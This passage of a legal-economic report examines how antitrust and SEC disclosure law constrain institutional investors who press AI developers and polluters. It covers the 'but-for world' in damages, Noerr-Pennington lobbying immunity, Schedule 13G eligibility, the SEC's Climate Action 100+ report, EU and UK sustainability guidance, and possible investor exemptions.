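A plaintiff challenging the requests that fall under the rule of reason would have to show that buyers were harmed. In the coal case, the states could point to higher prices and lower output. Kernodle contrasted this with *Brooke Group* (1993), in which the Supreme Court held that a jury may not infer harm from rising prices alone while output is growing. AI developers are selling more every year, and the price of a given ability is falling very quickly, so neither prices nor output would be evidence of harm.

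A plaintiff could still win by showing that, without the restraint, prices would have fallen faster or better models would have arrived sooner. Courts call this hypothetical market the "but-for world". Reconstructing it requires an estimate of how fast AI would otherwise have improved, and small errors in that estimate make a large difference to the result.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

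| Assumption | Cost after one year |
|---|---|
| 13-fold fall, no delay | $7.69 |
| 13-fold fall, with a one-month delay | $9.53 |
| 13-fold fall, with a three-month delay | $14.61 |
| 10-fold fall, no delay | $10.00 |
| 16-fold fall, no delay | $6.25 |

A one-month delay would raise the cost by about 24%, a large overcharge for an antitrust case. But the buyer would still pay less than a tenth of the original price. The managers' expert could say that the underlying rate of progress had simply slowed from 13-fold to 10-fold, and the data would not show who was right. A three-month delay would be easier to detect, but new chips or a single research breakthrough could still hide it.

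The developers' own records would be better evidence than prices. If they showed that Google postponed a model's release from March to June a week after hearing that its competitors would wait, a plaintiff would not need to estimate the industry's rate of progress to show that buyers had lost three months.

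## What investors can do at lower legal risk

Most of the antitrust risk in the hypothetical AI campaign came from the managers acting together and from some of their requests, which limited what developers could make. Investors can avoid both, but they lose some influence by avoiding either one, and American securities law restricts even an investor that acts alone.

### The main options

| Option | Protects against | Leaves exposed | Influence lost |
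|---|---|---|---|
| Decide alone and record the reasons | A Section 1 claim that investors agreed | A Section 7 claim about the investor's own shares | Assurance that other investors will join in |
| Tie each request to one company's financial risk | A claim that the investor was managing a whole industry | The same output-cutting request sent to every competitor | Arguments about harm to the public or the rest of the portfolio |
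| Cite an open standard from an independent body | A claim that investors or established companies rigged it | Standards that block sales or releases | Control over what the standard requires |
| Keep each company's plans confidential | A claim that the investor helped competitors exchange information | An agreement that a plaintiff can prove in other ways | The ability to reassure one company about another |
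| Let fund clients choose how to vote | Claims based on the manager's voting power | Meetings, public statements and the votes the manager still casts | Part of the voting block |
| Ask government for binding rules | Antitrust claims about the lobbying itself | Private pressure on companies at the same time | Speed |

A manager can help keep its decisions independent by adopting its voting policy before it talks to other investors, and it can document that independence by writing down at the time why it opposed a director. After discovery, a plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude independent action, and a dated memo based on the company's own filings makes independent action harder to rule out. The memo helps much less if the manager emailed another manager the same week to ask how that manager planned to vote.

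Investors can belong to an initiative and still vote differently from one another. InvestmentNews' *Climate Action 100+ signers colluding?* (2024) describes an analysis of how Climate Action 100+ members voted on 20 climate-related resolutions, in which the research firm Morningstar found "a wide range of voting approaches". This is evidence against a voting plan shared by all the members, but it doesn't rule out an understanding among a few of them.

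An investor can more easily defend a request that it can explain without mentioning any other company. For example, it might ask Alphabet how large its liability could be if someone used its models to commit a serious crime. Vanguard's settlement already limits it to explaining its requests this way.

A universal owner that can consider only each company's own interests loses its main argument. In the earlier example of two polluting companies, a company lost about 189 in profit if it alone installed cleaner equipment. An investor limited to that company's interests would ask for the equipment only if pollution was likely to cost the company at least that much in fines, lawsuits or lost customers. If outsiders bore all the harm, the investor would have no reason to ask, even though society would gain.

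Investors that cite a public standard also have an innocent explanation when their votes look alike. They reduce the risk further if they leave companies free to depart from the standard. Britain's corporate governance code, for example, lets a listed company either follow a provision or explain why it hasn't. An investor could ask each AI developer to do the same with the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

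Confidentiality matters most for investors that meet every competitor in an industry. The SEC's Regulation FD already bars companies from giving selected investors important unpublished information unless those investors promise to keep it confidential. An investor can also ask for past results instead of plans, or have a third party combine several companies' figures. Until 2023, American authorities had a guideline for such surveys, written for health care but widely used elsewhere. They generally accepted data more than three months old from at least five companies, none of which supplied over a quarter of any figure, so the four developers in the hypothetical campaign would have been too few.

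Letting clients choose how to vote directly reduces a manager's power. If a manager votes 8% of a company's shares and the clients who own half of those shares choose their own policies, the manager controls only 4%. But clients may still vote the same way, because many ready-made policies come from the same two proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis. Hunter (2026), in *SEC’s Closed Climate Probe Has Lessons for Asset Managers*, reports that a December 2025 executive order directed the SEC to examine whether proxy advisers can turn their clients into a group that acts together. The SEC has gone to court to obtain ISS's voting data.

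### Asking government for rules

Investors can generally ask a government to regulate an industry without breaking antitrust law, even if they ask jointly and would profit from the regulation. Lawyers call this protection Noerr-Pennington immunity, after two Supreme Court cases.

In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had campaigned publicly for laws that would hurt truckers, partly through groups that appeared independent. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit joint attempts to influence the passage or enforcement of laws, even if the companies want to damage their competitors and mislead the public. It reasoned that a representative government depends on people telling it what they want, and that Congress had not meant to restrict the right to petition.

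In *Pennington* (1965), large coal companies and the miners' union had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a higher minimum wage for companies that sold coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer. Smaller mines found the wage harder to pay. The Supreme Court held that such lobbying was lawful even if its purpose was to eliminate competition. BlackRock and State Street could therefore jointly ask Congress to cap coal production, although an agreement between them to press coal companies for the same cap might be illegal.

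Investors are lobbying to keep some of their influence. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) gives shareholders talking points for persuading Congress to oppose the SEC's plan to abolish the federal rule on shareholder proposals. Its evidence comes partly from the Council of Institutional Investors and the sustainability nonprofit Ceres.

The immunity doesn't cover a sham, which means using a government procedure to harm a competitor without caring about the result. A typical sham is a baseless lawsuit meant only to raise a competitor's costs. The immunity also doesn't usually cover pressure on a private standards body, which is why the steel conduit makers lost in *Allied Tube*.

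Investors also cannot restrain trade themselves in order to get a law passed. In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C. agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did. The lawyers argued that they were petitioning the government, but the Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal per se. Investors who agreed to make AI developers stop training until Congress passed a safety law would face a similar problem.

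Those investors might cite *Claiborne Hardware* (1982), in which the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi. But in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court noted that the Mississippi boycotters had wanted equal rights and no special economic advantage for themselves. A manager with billions of dollars invested in the industry would find it hard to make the same argument.

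Lobbying can still serve as evidence. In *Pennington*, the Court noted that a judge may let a jury hear about lobbying if it helps explain the defendants' other conduct. If investors and AI developers met to discuss a bill and the developers slowed down before it passed, a plaintiff would ask what else they had discussed.

Legislation is slow and may fail, but it reaches companies that shareholders can't influence. A law could bind OpenAI and privately owned coal mines, so publicly traded companies would not lose customers to them by complying.

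### When engagement threatens the short form

Large managers want to keep filing Schedule 13G, the short form for investors that do not seek to influence control. They generally have until 45 days after the end of the quarter to report a material change on this form, whereas Schedule 13D, the long form, would require them to report it within two business days (SEC 2017, since updated).

In February 2025, the SEC's staff described what could make investors ineligible to use Schedule 13G, the short disclosure form. Investors may tell a company what they think and how that might affect their votes. They risk losing eligibility if they recommend a specific change, for example in executive pay or environmental policy, and make their support for a director depend on it. Implying this condition can be enough, as when a manager explains that a company falls short of the manager's voting policy and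 hints that it will oppose a director unless the company improves.

Disclosure rules make acting alone a weaker option. A manager with its own written policy might face little risk under Section 1 of the Sherman Act if it voted against a director of an AI company that refused outside testing. But if it warned the company while there was still time to change the decision, it might have to file the longer disclosure form, Schedule 13D.

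The staff added three answers on September 2, 2026. A manager does not lose the short form just by attending a meeting that the company requested, asking the company to clarify its public statements, or discussing its views with someone seeking votes in a contested election. Goodwin's *SEC Staff Clarifies Schedule 13G Implications of Shareholder Engagement* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the February framework still applies, so the test is whether an investor is exchanging views or using its votes as leverage.

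The staff keep this test separate from antitrust law. An investor that cannot use the investment exemption in the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act because it tried to influence a company on some topic may still qualify for the short form. An investor may also qualify for the exemption but not the short form, so a manager has to check both.

### The report on Climate Action 100+ and Exxon

On October 7, 2026, the SEC published a report on its investigation into the 2021 Exxon election (Release 34-106611). It did so under Section 21(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which lets it publish what it learned as guidance without bringing a case.

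Part of the report concerns whether members of Climate Action 100+ had become a "group". Investors who together own more than 5% of a company and agree to act together in voting must disclose their combined holdings and their plans. Hunter describes how Climate Action 100+ changed its rules in April 2021 so that it could flag director elections, and then flagged the one at Exxon. Matching votes cast independently do not create a group, but the SEC thinks that coordinated votes after such a flag, together with efforts to influence other members, could be circumstantial evidence of an agreement.

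When BlackRock joined the initiative, it said it would keep sole discretion over its votes. The SEC would give that statement weight only if BlackRock's conduct matched it. After the election, the chief executive of Ceres, which helps run the initiative, emailed BlackRock: "Your votes helped to change the course of history." The email is weak evidence that BlackRock gave up its discretion, because campaigners also thank people who made up their own minds. Almazora reports more relevant details, including that some pension funds in the initiative had pushed the asset managers to take tougher positions.

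Hunter writes that the SEC found no violations, while Prentice and Kerber report only that it chose not to pursue charges. The second account is safer for investors to rely on, because an agency can decide against a case without approving of the conduct. One SEC official told the *Financial Times* that the participants "came very close to not being passive".

The group rule could also apply to investors that are individually below the threshold. State Street holds about 3.5% of Meta and BlackRock about 6.6%. On its own, State Street would not have to file either form, but if the two firms agreed on how to vote, they would have to report a combined stake of roughly 10%.

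Investors can legally form a group if they disclose it, but disclosure does not make an agreement to restrict output legal. Filing as a group might satisfy the SEC, but it would also give an antitrust plaintiff signed evidence that the investors had agreed to act together.

The law firm Cooley, cited by Hunter, sees some conflict between the report and the September guidance, which let investors discuss upcoming votes when a company asked them to. Large managers will probably be cautious until the SEC explains how the two fit together. The SEC's position could also change, since in October it had only two commissioners, both Republicans.

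### Whether investors have pulled back

Investors have become more careful in meetings. BlackRock and Vanguard resumed the company meetings they had cut back in early 2025, but in a different format. Mayer Brown's *New Schedule 13D and 13G CFIs* (2026) describes investors and companies sending agendas in advance and giving disclaimers about the purpose of their conversations.

Goldberg, Sasfai and colleagues (2026) found in *2026 Shareholder Proposal Season Early Review and Look Ahead to 2027* that shareholders again filed fewer proposals in 2026, mainly because there were fewer environmental and social ones. Glass Lewis' *Where Shareholders Stand* describes a slow decline in support for climate proposals in recent years, even though their number had grown over the past decade.

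It is much harder to show that legal risk caused the retreat. BlackRock's support for environmental and social proposals fell from more than 40% in 2021 to about 4% in the year to June 2024, before the states sued and before the SEC narrowed access to the short form. But Republican attorneys general had been raising antitrust concerns with BlackRock since 2022, so fear of a lawsuit may have contributed.

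Glass Lewis' *The Evolving Investor Approach to Climate* lists several other possible causes, including political opposition and a growing difference between American and foreign investors. Many companies had also adopted the basic climate reporting that shareholders requested in earlier proposals, so shareholders were voting on different kinds of request. A manager might therefore support fewer proposals without having changed its standards.

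Rule changes also affect which proposals reach a vote. Companies used to ask the SEC's staff whether they could leave a proposal off the ballot, but the staff announced that they would generally not respond to such requests in the 2026 season. *Shareholder Voting in an Era of Constraint*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that changes to this process have made it easier for companies to exclude proposals on environmental and social risks.

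The SEC's plan to abolish Rule 14a-8, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), would also let companies vote shareholders' proxies at their own discretion more often when someone raises a proposal that was not in the company's voting papers. Shareholders could opt out of giving companies that discretion.

### European and British guidance

European and British authorities have given companies much more guidance on how they can cooperate on sustainability. The guidance is mainly for competitors, but investors can use it to judge whether companies could lawfully agree to do what the investors want.

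The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability. The Commission is unlikely to object to agreements about companies' internal conduct, such as cutting plastic in their offices, or to industry-wide publicity campaigns. The guidelines also offer a safe harbour for sustainability standards that are open and voluntary, let any company exceed them, and limit the sharing of sensitive information to what the standard requires. In addition, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the companies it covers must have no more than 20% of the market.

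The leading AI developers together would exceed 20%, so they would have to show that their standard did not make models much more expensive or much worse. A common reporting format or test could probably meet that condition, but a rule that held back the most capable models might not.

An agreement outside the safe harbour can still be lawful if its benefits outweigh the harm, it restricts competition no more than necessary, buyers receive a fair share of the benefits, and substantial competition remains. The Commission counts benefits to society only if buyers in the affected market receive enough of them to offset their losses. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air.

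The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, went further in its *Green Agreements Guidance*, also from 2023. For agreements that fight climate change, it counts the benefits to all British consumers, whether or not they buy the product. It makes this exception because of the scale of the threat and Britain's binding climate commitments. The CMA also considers an agreement among one company's shareholders to vote for greener policies unlikely to break competition law. The guidance leaves open whether shareholders may make the same demand of every company in an industry.

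Whether a joint delay in releasing an AI model is lawful could depend on which approach applies. Suppose a country has 60 million people, and a delay costs its 20 million AI subscribers £240 million. The delay also lowers the chance of a £600 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points, and everyone would bear an equal share of the accident's cost. The expected benefit is £600 million, of which subscribers get £200 million. On the Commission's approach, the delay fails because subscribers lose more than they gain. It would pass if the CMA counted everyone's benefit, as it does for climate change.

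If the delay lowered the chance by only one in ten thousand, the benefit would be £60 million and the delay would fail on either approach. Nobody can measure such probabilities well enough to tell these cases apart. Climate benefits are easier to count because the British government publishes a value for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided.

The CMA's exception does not currently cover AI safety. The guidance is limited to environmental goals, and Britain has no binding target for AI risk comparable to its climate target. The argument from scale could justify extending the exception to AI, but the CMA would have to decide to do so. The Commission's definition of sustainability is broader and includes human rights and innovation, so some AI safety agreements might fit. The Commission also accepts that companies can sometimes suspend competition temporarily if doing so does not affect competition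 afterwards. That may help justify a short pause, though developers that stopped improving their models might have trouble proving that later competition would be unaffected.

Companies can ask the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) about a planned agreement. The CMA does not expect to fine companies that told it everything relevant and followed its advice, but it cannot stop a customer from suing them for damages.

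### An exemption for investors

The proposals in Congress to protect safety agreements are designed for AI developers. An exemption for investors would need to protect their joint requests to companies in which they own shares.

Supporters of coordinated stewardship could argue that some problems require joint action. Hanawalt and Fitch point out that the first companies to switch to clean energy bear heavy costs. Alliances can reduce that disadvantage by encouraging others to switch too. Amelia Miazad, a law professor, argues that investors, companies and governments in many countries cannot keep cooperating on climate change without institutions to support them. Miazad credits investor alliances with persuading some of the largest emitters to promise cuts.

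The threat of triple damages may also deter investors from making lawful requests. A clear exemption would help most with requests like outside testing, which a court would probably allow but a cautious lawyer might still advise against.

*Climate Control*, a congressional committee's 2024 interim report, calls Climate Action 100+ and its allies a "climate cartel". The committee had collected more than 272,000 documents by then. Even Hanawalt and Fitch, who criticise the coal lawsuit, take seriously the worry about unaccountable "private governance".

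Dairy farming shows how an antitrust exemption can shelter cuts in output. In 1922, Congress let farmers form cooperatives to sell their products jointly. Between 2003 and 2010, dairy cooperatives ran a programme that paid farmers to slaughter about 500,000 cows, which reduced the supply of milk. When consumers sued, the cooperatives relied partly on the exemption in their defence, then settled for $52 million in 2016.

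An investor exemption could have the same effect. In the earlier example of a universal owner in a polluting industry, most of the cut in output came from weaker competition. An official reviewing such a campaign would see that investors asked for less pollution and got it, and might approve the whole cut, including the part that came from weaker competition.

The wording of an exemption would therefore matter a great deal. An exemption limited to requests for safety policies would do little harm, but investors hardly need protection to make those requests. They would need it to ask for a pause in training, which is also the request that developers could most easily exploit.

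Congress could limit investors' liability to actual losses if they notified the government of a campaign and did not ask companies to restrict output. Investors would then not face triple damages, but courts could still stop a harmful campaign. If a campaign did ask companies to restrict output, an authority could approve it in advance. Australia's competition authority already approves agreements this way when their public benefits outweigh the harm. It consults the public first, and its approval usually lasts for a fixed period. But an authority reviewing a campaign about AI would have to weigh dangers that experts still dispute.

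A federal exemption would also have to override state antitrust laws, or state attorneys general could bring much the same claims under those laws, as they have in the coal case. Even with such an exemption, large managers would have to meet the SEC's conditions for Schedule 13G, and Vanguard would remain bound by its settlement.
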